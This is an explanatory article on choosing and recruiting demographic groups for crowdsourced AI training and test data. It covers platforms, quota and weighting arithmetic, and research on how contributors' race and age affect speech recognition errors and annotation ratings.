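# Choosing and recruiting demographic groups for crowdsourced AI datasets

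## What a demographically targeted dataset is and how one is made

A demographically targeted dataset is a collection of writing, speech, images or ratings used to train or test an AI system. Its makers recruit people by characteristics such as age or race and set the numbers for each group beforehand. For instance, a team might want 600 recorded conversations, a quarter of them from Black speakers aged 55 or over. The people who produce or judge the content are called contributors.

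Such a team usually uses a crowdsourcing platform, a website that offers small paid tasks or studies to a large pool of registered people. Members of the pool choose whether to join and which tasks to take, so they form an opt-in sample rather than one drawn at random from a population. Much of the difficulty in building these datasets comes from this self-selection. Most of the evidence about them comes from the United States and the United Kingdom, where Prolific, a London-based platform, has most of its participants.

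### Producing data and judging it

Some contributors produce data by writing essays, reading sentences aloud into a phone, holding conversations or taking photographs. Others, called annotators, label, rate or compare existing content. An annotator might mark whether a picture contains a dog, score a chatbot's reply for safety, or pick the better of two answers.

The same person can write training data and then annotate it within weeks. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya who lost her content-marketing work to AI and signed up with Mercor, a San Francisco company that sells training data. On her first project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made an answer ideal. Each task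 took hours. The project ended within days, and Mercor then offered her annotation work. She rated conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of them apparently people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English, on how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. A copywriter and a learner in Vietnam may well disagree about what tone is suitable, but the data records only the copywriter's opinion.

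The two sorts of work enter a model at different points. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, most of which nobody commissioned. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, and this is where text like Katya's ideal answers comes in. Preferences usually come after that. Annotators see two answers to the same question and choose one, and from many thousands of such choices a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r*. A common rule connects the scores to the choices:

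P(annotators prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If 60 of every 100 annotators choose answer A over answer B, the reward model's scores for the two answers end up about 0.4 apart, since ln(60/40) ≈ 0.4. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Because the reward model is trained only on the pooled choices, its scores reflect the preferences of whatever mix of people made them.

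Written criteria for judging work are a newer product. A program either runs or fails, so a model can practise coding by trial and error, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. According to 凤凰网, AI companies have therefore spent billions of dollars on professionals who write down what makes work in their field good.

Developers also use both the data people produce and the judgements they make for testing. They hold back some recordings or labelled examples and compare the model's output with them, so the mix of groups matters here too. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 5% of words wrong for most speakers and 30% wrong for one group. If that group supplies 4% of the test recordings, the overall error rate is 6%, and nobody looking at the average would notice a problem.

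### How the platforms work

For two decades, much of this work went through Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which opened in 2005. Amazon closed it permanently on 30 September 2026 (*Closure FAQs*, 2026). MTurk still matters here because researchers ran so many studies on it. In *Research in the Crowdsourcing Age, a Case Study*, for the Pew Research Center, Hitlin (2016) counted more than 800 published in 2015 alone.

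On MTurk, a "requester" posted a task, wrote the directions, set a reward and stated which qualifications a worker needed, such as living in a certain country, having a good record on the site or passing a test. Amazon took a commission on top of the reward. A requester looking for older or Black workers could run a short paid survey first, then open the real task only to people whose answers fitted. Workers could start accepting tasks as soon as they registered with Amazon, first come, first served. In the week of December 2015 that Hitlin analysed, 61% of the postings paid ten cents or less. The most common job was copying information out of pictures, often of sales receipts, followed by transcription. About half of the workers who told Pew their earnings reported less than $5 an hour, though they were volunteers answering a survey on the site and may not have been typical.

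The requester had 30 days to approve or reject a finished task, after which it was approved automatically, and could add a bonus. Rejected work earned nothing, so the worker carried most of the risk. *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026) describes mass rejections, suspensions by faulty algorithms, and bans on people just for sharing an internet address with a relative. Kauffman relied on the site as a full-time job and later organised its workers.

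Prolific admits people more slowly. Participants must be over 18 and live in a supported country. According to Prolific's *Participant FAQs*, these countries include most members of the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries. New arrivals generally join a waitlist, which Prolific uses to balance demographics and expertise in the pool, according to its *What is the sign-up waitlist?* People it invites must verify an email address, a phone number and an identity document. Prolific compares the document with the date of birth, country and gender they gave when they joined, and permanently bans anyone whose details don't match. It doesn't list race among the details it checks, so researchers who recruit by race rely on what participants report about themselves.

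Participants also answer profile questions, which researchers can use for prescreening, or admitting people to a task based on their earlier answers. A researcher opens an account, adds funds, describes the study, sets the reward and picks the filters. According to Prolific's *How do I choose who takes my study?*, the company cannot guarantee anything about the demographics of those who finish if the researcher picks no filters. An algorithm distributes access among eligible people, and those with access can take a place until the study is full.

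Recruiting this way is fast. Prolific's *What are the advantages and limitations of an online sample?* reports that a study of about 100 people on its platform typically fills in two to two and a half hours. The same guide acknowledges that this speed affects who takes part. A study that opens on a Monday morning attracts different people from one that opens that evening, and participants choose studies by topic, pay and length. A filter for people over 55 therefore recruits only those who were online and found the task appealing.

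The researcher reviews the submissions and approves or rejects them, much as on MTurk. The researcher pays the participants' rewards, a platform fee and, where it applies, value-added tax. Sacra's investor research piece *$350M/year Mercor for human personality* puts the fee on Prolific's original marketplace at 33% to 43% of the rewards, so a $10 reward costs $13.30 to $14.30 before tax.

### Who sells contributor data in late 2026

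AI developers now appear to spend far more with specialist firms than on open platforms. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿*, a Chinese account of a report in The Information. Sacra's *Prolific* estimates that Prolific's revenue from all customers was running at $350 million a year in April 2026, or roughly $175 million per half-year. Mercor's sales to model builders alone would then be about three times Prolific's total revenue. The two companies may count revenue differently, and the Prolific figure is an outside estimate, but the gap is wide. It was probably growing, since Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, reports that Mercor's annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June. Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI sell similar services.

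More money does not mean more people, however. Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue on to its contractors, some of whom are expensive. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for lawyers in October (PYMNTS, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, 2026). Mercor's chief executive, Foody, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that its network includes more than five million experts, but Mercor says only about 30,000 professionals work on its platform in a given week. Prolific claims over 200,000 active participants.

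The specialist firms mostly select people for what they know. A panel of tax lawyers has some mix of ages and races, but nobody chose that mix. Prolific has moved towards the same customers, and Sacra reports that in 2024 it shifted to large contracts with AI companies that bundle pay, recruitment and quality checks. But Sacra says these customers also want verified people whom they can divide by demographics. A platform like Prolific is therefore a more natural place to start for a team that needs 150 Black contributors aged 55 or over, whatever their jobs.

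### Representative and balanced samples

Suppose the team can pay for 600 places. It sorts people into cells, each a combination of characteristics, such as Black women aged 55 or over. It then gives each cell a quota, the number of places reserved for it. The table uses four cells, ignoring sex for simplicity. The population shares are round figures, close to those for US adults.

| Cell | Share of US adults (approximate) | Quota, matched to the population | Quota, split equally |
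|---|---|---|---|
| Black, 55 or over | 4% | 24 | 150 |
| Black, 18 to 54 | 8% | 48 | 150 |
| Not Black, 55 or over | 34% | 204 | 150 |
| Not Black, 18 to 54 | 54% | 324 | 150 |
| Total | 100% | 600 | 600 |

The matched quotas give a representative sample, which has the same shares as a population on the chosen characteristics. The equal quotas give a balanced sample. Prolific sells both, calling the balanced kind a "quota sample" and offering the representative kind only for the UK and US populations. A representative sample may still differ from the population on characteristics that weren't chosen. For example, the 24 older Black contributors could all be retired teachers who enjoy surveys.

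### Three aims that pull apart

A team that wants its data to reflect a whole population will prefer the matched column. If every Black contributor aged 55 or over prefers answer B to answer A, and all the other groups split evenly, A wins 48% of the comparisons in the matched sample, as it would in the whole population. In the balanced sample, A wins only 37.5%, and a reward model trained on that sample would learn a preference that the country as a whole does not have.

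The team can correct for this by weighting, which means counting some contributors more than others so that the totals match the population. Each older Black contributor would count as 0.16 of a person and each younger contributor who is not Black as 2.16. Weighting makes the overall figure somewhat less precise. For an answer that about half of people give, the 95% margin of error rises from 4 percentage points to about 5.

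Comparing groups calls for the balanced column. The margin of error for a proportion *p* among *n* people is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). When *p* is one half, that comes to 20 points for 24 people and 8 points for 150. With the matched sample, then, the team could report that 50% of older Black contributors found a reply offensive and would have to add that the true figure might be 30% or 70%. Weighting is no help here, because it cannot supply opinions from people who never took part. (The formula assumes random draws. Opt-in samples are not random, so the real uncertainty is larger by some unknown amount.)

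Neither column suits a team that wants to help the people current models serve worst. If a speech recogniser fails mainly on older Black speakers, 324 recordings of younger people who are not Black will do little to improve it, and the team might sensibly give the first cell 400 places, or all 600. The resulting dataset would be useless for describing the country and poor for comparing groups. The matched dataset could agree exactly with the census and still leave the recogniser failing the same people. It would then be representative but inequitable, because some groups would benefit from the data much less than others.

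The third aim also depends on the second, because a team has to find out where a model fails before it can recruit people to help fix the failure, and that takes a test set with enough people from every group. A project that can afford two datasets would do better to build a balanced one for testing and an unbalanced one for training than to look for a single split that serves every aim. If it can't afford both, it has to decide which aim comes first, preferably before setting quotas.

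### The order of the work

The team first decides whether contributors' age or race changes the data enough to be worth paying for. If it does, the team chooses its groups and defines them clearly enough for a stranger to apply the definitions. These specify, for example, the age at which "older" begins and which group includes a person with one Black parent. The team then finds out how many people in each group the platform can reach, because it can't fill a quota of 150 if only 90 will ever respond.

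Once the study opens, the cells fill at different speeds, and when one stalls the team must decide which requirement to give up first. Scarce contributors may also need higher rewards, which leaves less of the budget for recruiting others. As the work arrives, the team checks that contributors are who they said they were and that their answers are good enough to keep. If cells are still empty, it can recruit outside the platforms. Some teams leave the group out instead. A team can also do this at the start, almost without noticing, by choosing only groups it already knows it can fill.

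## How much a contributor's age and race change the data

Recruiting by age or race takes money and time, and its effect depends on the kind of data. Researchers have repeatedly measured large differences by race in recorded speech in the United States. Age makes less difference to speech than one might expect, at least below about 80. For judgements, the effect depends on what the team wants to know. Groups differ on average when people rate offence or safety, but members of the same group also disagree a great deal.

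### Black and white speakers

A speech recogniser's word error rate is the number of words it gets wrong, misses or adds, divided by the number of words the person said. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers through commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, using clips matched on length and on the speaker's age and sex. The error rate averaged 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five systems had a gap of roughly that proportion. The gap was wider among clips with an error rate above one half, which makes a transcript close to useless. About 23% of the Black speakers' clips were above that level, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers' clips.

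Error rates also varied widely among Black speakers, so race alone did not explain the errors. The Black speakers came from three places. In Rochester, New York, their median error rate was 20%, about the same as for white speakers in Sacramento. In Princeville, a small and almost entirely Black town in North Carolina, it was 38%. Koenecke and colleagues then hand-coded 150 clips for features of African American English, a variety with its own regular pronunciation and grammar. Speakers in Princeville used these features most and speakers in Rochester least, the same order as for errors. Rochester supplied only 13 speakers, so its low error rate could be due to chance in who agreed to be interviewed. Still, a team that had recruited all its Black speakers there would have found almost no racial gap.

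Pronunciation seems to explain more of the errors than vocabulary or grammar does, because the gap between Black and white speakers was just as large when they said identical phrases. But all the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the East, so some of the gap may be regional.

Those five systems are old, and recognisers have improved a lot since. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine newer ones on Fair-Speech, a Meta dataset in which paid participants in the United States give commands to a smart speaker. All nine had a higher error rate for Black speakers than for any other ethnic group. The table shows five of the nine.

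| Recogniser | Black speakers | White speakers | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small (OpenAI) | 18.6% | 10.5% | 8.1 | 1.8 |
| Whisper-large-v3 (OpenAI) | 10.2% | 9.4% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B (NVIDIA) | 11.7% | 4.9% | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Granite-Speech-8B (IBM) | 12.1% | 7.6% | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B (Alibaba) | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 | 3.0 |

Qwen3-ASR-1.7B has the lowest error rate for Black speakers but the worst ratio of Black to white speakers' error rates. Whisper-large-v3 has nearly closed the gap, partly because it also does badly with white speakers. A team that reports only the ratio would steer Black users towards a recogniser that gets more of their words wrong.

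A raw comparison like this can still mislead, because the groups in a dataset differ in more than race. In Fair-Speech, men had about twice the error rate of women, but the men were also much more likely to be Black. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, therefore compared only speakers who matched on every other recorded trait, including first language and social background. The differences by age disappeared, as did any consistent difference between men and women, but the Black–white difference remained in all three models they tested. The models were fairly old, but this is the best evidence that the gap isn't a result of who signed up.

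Two studies from late 2026 suggest that bigger models won't fix the problem by themselves. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) examines two features in 10,036 utterances from 223 Black speakers, dropping the last consonant of a cluster ("tes'" for "test") and leaving out "is" or "are" ("She happy"). The missing verb did more damage to the whole transcript. Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

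*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets. The gap between mainstream accents and the worst-served accent shrank reliably on only two of them. Most of the speakers learned English as a second language, so this is indirect evidence about Black Americans. The paper also found that only 12 of 61 evaluations published by the systems' developers took any account of accent, which may matter more here. Developers who rarely test for a gap have little reason to close it. Neither study covers systems from the second half of 2026, so the gap could be smaller now.

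For a team building a test set, Herron and colleagues also give a rule for the number of speakers *n* needed in each group:

n ≈ 2 × (z_α + z_β)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the gap in error rate the team wants to detect, and σ is the spread in error rate among individual speakers. The two *z* values depend on the rates of false alarms and misses the team accepts. At the customary 5% for false alarms and 20% for misses, they add up to 2.8. With a gap of 10 points and a spread of 15, the team needs about 35 speakers per group. With a gap of 5 points, closer to those in the table, and the same spread, it needs about 140, so the 150 places per cell in the balanced sample described earlier would be just enough. Recording each person for longer helps only a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between people.

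### Older speakers

The headline figures for older people are all over the place. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, tested seven recognisers on English speakers aged 50 or over and found error rates of 0.2% to 2.9%. In *GigaSpeechBench* (2026), the rates for older English speakers run from 13.5% to 36.9%. Whisper-large-v3 appears in both, at 0.2% and 16.7%. The speakers can hardly explain that. Tay and colleagues filtered existing recordings for quality, while *GigaSpeechBench* uses unscripted talk from YouTube. Neither benchmark includes younger adults recorded in the same way, so neither can show what age does. (Tay and colleagues also found error rates of 19% to 53% for older Chinese speakers, so even the good result for English doesn't carry over to other languages.)

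When researchers compared age groups under similar conditions, the effect of age mostly disappeared. *How ready is speech-to-text for psychological language research?* (2024) reports word error rates of 2.5% to 3.4% for 100 younger and 92 older adults speaking freely, with slightly worse transcripts for the younger group. Ginjala and colleagues found that, of the age groups in Fair-Speech, Whisper-large-v3 transcribed speakers aged 46 to 65 worst, while Qwen3-ASR-1.7B transcribed them best. This difference seems to reflect the models or the sample more than the effect of ageing on voices. Fair-Speech also has no speakers over 65.

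Dementia seems to affect speech recognition more than age does. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) tested small and medium versions of Whisper on recordings of 83 older Americans reading the same commands to an Amazon Echo. Error averaged 32% for people with dementia and about 12% for people without cognitive impairment. Error was about the same for people with mild impairment as for those with none. Once the analysis accounted for dementia, age had no detectable effect. The gap between people with and without dementia was narrower for the medium version, so the best current systems may do better. Only seven of the 83 speakers were Black, which leaves the combination of old age, dementia and African American English almost untested.

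Very old age may be a separate problem. *WildElder* (2025), a dataset of older Chinese speakers, shows error rates fairly stable between 70 and 85 and markedly higher after that. *Accuracy of Speech-to-Text Transcription in a Digital Cognitive Assessment for Older Adults* finds that automatic transcripts changed scores on only one of a set of memory and thinking tests, and only for people aged 80 or over.

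So a quota that starts at 55 and fills up with healthy people in their late fifties would mostly give a speech team data it could get from younger speakers. The quota might even do harm if the team then announced that its recogniser works for older people.

It is also uncertain whether training on older voices helps. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues, 2025) took recordings of older Dutch adults using a health chatbot and compared how well general recognisers and ones tuned for older Dutch speakers handled them. The general ones performed better. The test was small, and a different tuning set might have done better, but the result is another reason to build the test set first.

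### Ratings of offence, politeness and safety

Judgements have no correct transcript to check against, so researchers compare groups of annotators with one another. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) had three pools of annotators rate 25,500 comments from a news-commenting platform: African American annotators, LGBTQ annotators, and people who belonged to neither group. Five people from each pool rated each comment, giving 382,500 ratings. An annotator's pool made a statistically significant difference to ratings of comments about identity. The researchers also trained a separate model on each pool's ratings and compared the models' scores on new comments, which is the right test for a dataset builder because disagreement among annotators matters only if it changes the model.

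The researchers chose comments with identity in mind, so the result applies to content where a difference between groups is most likely. It is weak evidence about other content, such as rude comments in an argument about parking.

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduces POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people on Prolific, in samples that matched the US population on sex, age and race. Separate groups rated how offensive Reddit comments were, rated the politeness of emails, rewrote emails to be more polite, and answered reading-comprehension questions. Black annotators rated the same comments as more offensive than other groups did, and people over 60 rated them as more offensive than middle-aged people did. Men and women did not differ in their offensiveness ratings, but women rated the emails as less polite than men did.

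These are average differences, and they are based on relatively few people. The 13,036 offensiveness ratings came from 262 annotators, of whom only about 30 would be Black in a sample matched to the population. By the same arithmetic as for speakers, comparing 30 people with the other 230 will reliably detect only a gap of more than half a standard deviation between annotators. Smaller differences could easily have been missed, as could age differences among Black annotators.

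*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) instead collected many opinions on few items, asking people to judge whether conversations with a chatbot were safe. In the smaller of its two parts, 123 annotators in the United States, recruited in roughly equal numbers by race, rated all 350 conversations. In the larger part, annotators in the United States and India gave each of 990 conversations 60 to 70 ratings. Most safety datasets collect three or five ratings per item and keep the majority answer, which discards minority views. With 60 or more ratings, researchers can check whether the people who object to a reply have something in common.

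In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), a team that overlaps with the makers of DICES, analysed 101,286 safety ratings with a statistical model that allows traits to combine. Race and gender together predicted ratings in ways that neither did alone, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. A team that set separate quotas for race and gender, without checking the combinations, could have recruited hardly any of the people whose ratings differed most. But each extra trait multiplies the number of cells. Splitting 123 people by five racial groups and three age bands leaves about eight in each cell.

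### When the group itself disagrees

Contributors recruited from the group that a text concerns may still disagree about it. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied slurs that Black people, LGBTQ people and women have partly reclaimed as words of solidarity. They had 21 members of these communities judge 100 social-media posts for each of three slurs. The judgments included whether they would report the post as hate speech.

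Agreement between annotators, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.21 for posts with the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. Alpha is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. The six people who judged the posts with the n-word all came through professional networks for under-represented groups in AI, so they were probably more alike in education than Black Americans in general, but they still agreed barely more than chance.

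Some of that disagreement may come from the task, since the annotators received no training and a short post often gives no clue about who wrote it. The study also had no comparison group of outsiders, so it cannot show that members are no better than anyone else at judging these posts. There is some evidence that current tools miss the members' view. Perspective, a widely used automatic toxicity scorer, generally matched the members' judgements better when they imagined that an outsider had written the post, except with the b-word. A dataset builder cannot count on five Black annotators and a majority vote to produce "the Black view" of a post, because there may not be one.

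### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is drawing a conclusion about an individual from their group's average. Women are shorter than men on average, but it doesn't follow that a particular woman is shorter than a particular man.

Suppose people rate how offensive a comment is from 1 to 5, and older annotators average 3.2 while younger annotators average 2.8. Within each group, the ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 (ignoring the scale's limits at 1 and 5). With 150 people in each group, the difference of 0.4 has a margin of error of about 0.23, so a researcher would correctly report that older people find the comment more offensive.

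The two groups are the same size, so each average lies 0.2 from the overall mean of 3.0. The variance between groups is 0.2² = 0.04, and the variance within groups is 1. Age therefore accounts for 0.04 / 1.04, or about 4%, of the variation in individual ratings. A randomly chosen older person gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen younger one only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

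The same numbers can still change a decision. A moderator who removes any comment with an average rating above 3 would remove this one based on the older group's average and keep it based on the younger group's. But 42% of the older people would rate it below 3, so a team that recruits one older annotator to represent them has a 42% chance of reaching the wrong verdict. The chance falls to about a third with five older annotators, 16% with 25, and under 1% with 150. Both sides of the argument over demographics can be right about this example, since one is talking about averages and the other about individuals.

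In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographics help predict how an individual annotator will label comments. They began with a model that learns each annotator's habits separately and predicts whether that person will label a new comment as toxic. Adding parts shared by all annotators of the same age group, gender, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve the predictions.

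The result is real but narrower than the paper's title may suggest. The model already had each annotator's own labels, and age adds little to a prediction based on how that person rates comments. The traits also did not include race. Group averages can still differ even when demographic traits don't improve predictions for individuals, as in the example above.

Later work has mostly pointed the same way. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski joined with Pei and Jurgens, the makers of POPQUORN, and others to train language models on several rating tasks at once. The models did get better at predicting individuals, but mainly by learning each annotator's habits and hardly at all by connecting demographics to ratings. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, found that the background variables in existing datasets of subjective ratings explained less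 than 10% of the variance. (They were asking whether a language model could stand in for people of a given background.)

If demographics explain less than 10% of the variance, that is a reason to stop recruiting by them when the goal is to predict individuals, but not when it is to describe groups. In a comparison of two equal groups, a trait that explains 10% of the variance corresponds to a gap of two-thirds of a standard deviation between the group averages, which is larger than the gap in the example. The evidence against demographics therefore doesn't contradict Goyal and colleagues, or Pei and Jurgens. It does weaken the case for the common practice of recruiting two or three people per group and treating their answers as the group's, which both camps should oppose.

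### Attitudes and experience as better predictors

An annotator's beliefs may predict their ratings better than their demographics do. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) asked annotators about their beliefs as well as their backgrounds. Conservative annotators, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A white annotator and a Black annotator with similar beliefs may therefore agree more than two white annotators whose beliefs differ.

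In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) could predict an annotator's ratings from demographics and also from opinions about online content. They found that a few unintrusive questions about people's experiences online made it largely unnecessary to ask about demographics. So a team that wants to know how particular annotators will rate can ask them a few questions, or have them rate some trial items, before it looks at their age or race.

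Recruiting people with relevant experience may not be enough to change the ratings. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, recruited 104 people on Prolific to rate ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Half had direct experience of the topic, such as having migrated themselves. They found the posts more relevant to them, but their harm ratings did not differ from the other half's. Ratings did rise when a chatbot first had a short conversation with annotators about their own lives in relation to the topic. Average harm went from 2.78 to 3.12 on a five-point scale, and the share of "clearly harmful" ratings from 9.5% to 17.3%.

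Both results are uncertain. With 52 people in each group, the study would usually fail to detect a difference between experienced and inexperienced annotators smaller than about half a standard deviation. It screened for migration, religion, gender and sexuality, so it did not test race or age. The conversation may also have hinted that the researchers expected people to find harm. Munir and colleagues reply that a hint would have made the annotators agree more, and they agreed less. But agreement would also fall if only some people took the hint. The posts were written to be ambiguous, so the effect on ordinary posts is probably smaller.

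When a team recruits annotators by attitude, it is hard to define a representative sample. A census gives the share of Americans who are Black and over 55, but no comparable count exists for most beliefs. A team could also predetermine the result by choosing annotators whose views it likes, which is harder to do with demographic quotas, though they are cruder. A reasonable compromise is to recruit by demographics when the aim is to describe groups, and to record attitudes and experience as well to help explain the differences.

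### Which tasks justify targeting

Targeting by race is best justified for speech data, especially test recordings from Black Americans. The quota should also cover how people speak and where they come from, because a panel of Black speakers who use little African American English could hide a recogniser's errors on that dialect. Scripted reading captures pronunciation, but recognisers must also handle sentences like "She happy", which people produce only when they talk freely. For age, the evidence supports recruiting people over 80 and people with dementia, but gives little support to a general "55 and over" quota.

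For ratings of offensive or unsafe content, targeting by race makes sense when the content concerns race and the team will report each group's answers separately. This requires dozens of people per cell, and preferably more than a hundred. The case for targeting by age is weaker here, since it rests mainly on modest average differences like those in POPQUORN. If the team will merge all the answers into one majority label, a careful mix of annotators changes that label only when the groups differ enough to shift the majority.

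When a task has a right answer, such as whether a picture contains a dog, there is little reason to expect a 70-year-old and a 30-year-old to disagree. Accuracy on POPQUORN's reading-comprehension questions does differ by age and race, though, which Pei and Jurgens connect with unequal access to education and economic opportunity. The sensible response is a skills test open to people of any background, because using race as a shortcut for skill would be discriminatory and would repeat the ecological fallacy.

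## How researchers choose and define the groups

A team that wants to recruit by age or race still has to decide which ages and races to include, and research on group differences rarely settles this. Researchers who build these datasets usually explain their choice in a paragraph or two. They may choose a group because earlier studies found that models work badly for it, because the law protects it from discrimination, or because the task needs knowledge that its members have. Their reasons may also concern recruiting: the platform already has a category for the group, enough of its members are available, or the budget covers recruiting them.

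To tell a reason about the data from a reason about recruiting, suppose that recruiting were free and everyone in the world had an account on the platform. Only the reason about the data would still apply. Convenience can still justify a choice, since a team may learn more from 150 people in a roughly suitable group than from three people in exactly the right one. But a team that chooses a group for convenience should account for that when it describes its results.

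### Reasons about the data

*Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) examines whose reasoning language models resemble. The researchers recruited annotators by age and ethnicity because earlier studies had linked both to unequal performance in language software. This is a good reason, but it favours groups that have already been studied. If nobody has measured how well a model serves rural Americans, a team can't cite a performance gap as a reason to recruit them, and the next dataset will probably leave them out too.

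The same paper treats fairness as how performance varies across legally protected attributes. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Biases in Collective Decision-Making*, were similarly concerned about errors that disadvantage protected groups, so they asked people to judge news headlines about sex, ethnicity and age. But the law is a poor guide to exactly how to define the groups. US federal law against age discrimination at work covers people aged 40 or over, while Britain's Equality Act covers people of any age. A team that followed the law literally would split participants at 40 in the US but have no age to split them at in Britain. Both countries also protect religion and disability, but neither study recruited by those attributes.

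Sometimes the task determines which group to recruit. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked when Black Americans want a chatbot to use African American English, so they recruited only Black Americans.

### Reasons about recruiting

Jakobsen and colleagues acknowledge that their choices were partly practical. They took their ethnic categories from the profile questions on Prolific, which defines ethnicity as a feeling of belonging to a group that shares ancestry, colour, language or religion. A team not limited to Prolific's categories might well have asked something narrower, such as which variety of English people grew up speaking.

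The researchers limited the study to three ethnic groups because they had to balance variety among annotators against variety among texts while keeping the study affordable and the pay fair. Their design required 248 annotators per group, so adding Asian annotators would have increased the total by a third.

The researchers split people in their late thirties, partly to follow earlier work on language and age and partly to guarantee enough workers in every cell. It is unclear which reason mattered more. Abels and colleagues made a larger concession to availability, setting no quotas for age or ethnicity because balancing either is "more challenging" on Prolific.

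### Six cells on Prolific

The Jakobsen study published counts that show what the researchers lost with each choice. They began with three existing collections of text: sentences from customer reviews, sentences from film reviews, and multiple-choice common-sense questions. Annotators chose a label, such as "positive" or "negative", or picked an answer, then marked the words that had led them to it. Researchers call these words a rationale. Someone who found the sentence "The art exhibit has a lot to offer" positive might mark "a lot to offer".

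Combining three ethnic groups (Black, Latino and white) with two age groups (under 36 and an "old" group over 37) gave six demographic groups. Leaving out people aged 36 and 37 created a gap between the two age groups.

Each annotator worked on about ten items, and one person from every cell annotated each item. The 480 customer-review sentences therefore needed 48 people per cell, the 263 film-review sentences needed 26, and the 500 questions needed 50. Nobody could join more than one task. Pay averaged £7.10 an hour.

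Before starting, annotators filled in a short survey about themselves. The researchers later compared the answers with the Prolific profiles used for recruitment. They replaced people whose ethnicity didn't match, along with a smaller number who gave the wrong age or failed an attention check. They recruited 929 people and kept 744. The table adds up the published counts for the three tasks.

| Cell | Recruited | Kept | Share removed |
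|---|---|---|---|
| Black, 38 or over | 131 | 124 | 5% |
| Black, 35 or under | 139 | 124 | 11% |
| Latino, 38 or over | 188 | 124 | 34% |
| Latino, 35 or under | 201 | 124 | 38% |
| White, 38 or over | 135 | 124 | 8% |
| White, 35 or under | 135 | 124 | 8% |
| Total | 929 | 744 | 20% |

Latino annotators were 42% of the people recruited and 76% of the people removed. In the common-sense task, the team recruited 85 young Latino annotators and kept 50. In the film-review task, it recruited 53 older ones and kept 26. Many Latino recruits had reported in the survey that they were white.

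Jakobsen and colleagues don't regard these answers as necessarily wrong, because many people identify with more than one ethnicity, but they removed these annotators anyway. If Latino annotators who also call themselves white reason more like white annotators than other Latino annotators do, removing them makes the two groups look further apart than they are. Other researchers can check this because the team published the removed annotators' work along with the rest.

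The quotas did not cover sex. Among the film-review annotators, women made up 69% of the older Black group and 31% of the younger Latino group, so some of the difference between those groups could come from sex.

### Whose reasoning the models matched

Because people who choose different labels naturally mark different words, the researchers compared rationales only on items where all six cells had chosen the same label: 209 customer-review sentences, 152 film-review sentences and 161 questions. White annotators' rationales were on average the most similar to everyone else's. Young Black annotators' rationales were the least similar, especially on the two review tasks.

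The researchers then trained 16 language models on the same tasks and used two methods to estimate which words had most influenced each model's answer. From each sentence they took about as many words as people in a given group typically marked, which was roughly 30%. They scored the overlap between the model's words and the annotator's with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

*P* is the share of the model's words that the annotator also marked, and *R* is the share of the annotator's words that the model also picked. If the annotator marked four words, and the model picked three, including two of those four, then *P* is 2/3, *R* is 1/2 and F1 is 0.57. F1 is 1 when the model picks exactly the words the annotator marked.

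On the review tasks, the models matched older annotators better than younger ones in every ethnic group, except that on film reviews they matched younger white annotators better than older white ones. Scores on the common-sense questions differed little between groups. Across the 16 models, the average score was 0.29, and the gap between the best-matched and worst-matched cells averaged about 0.05.

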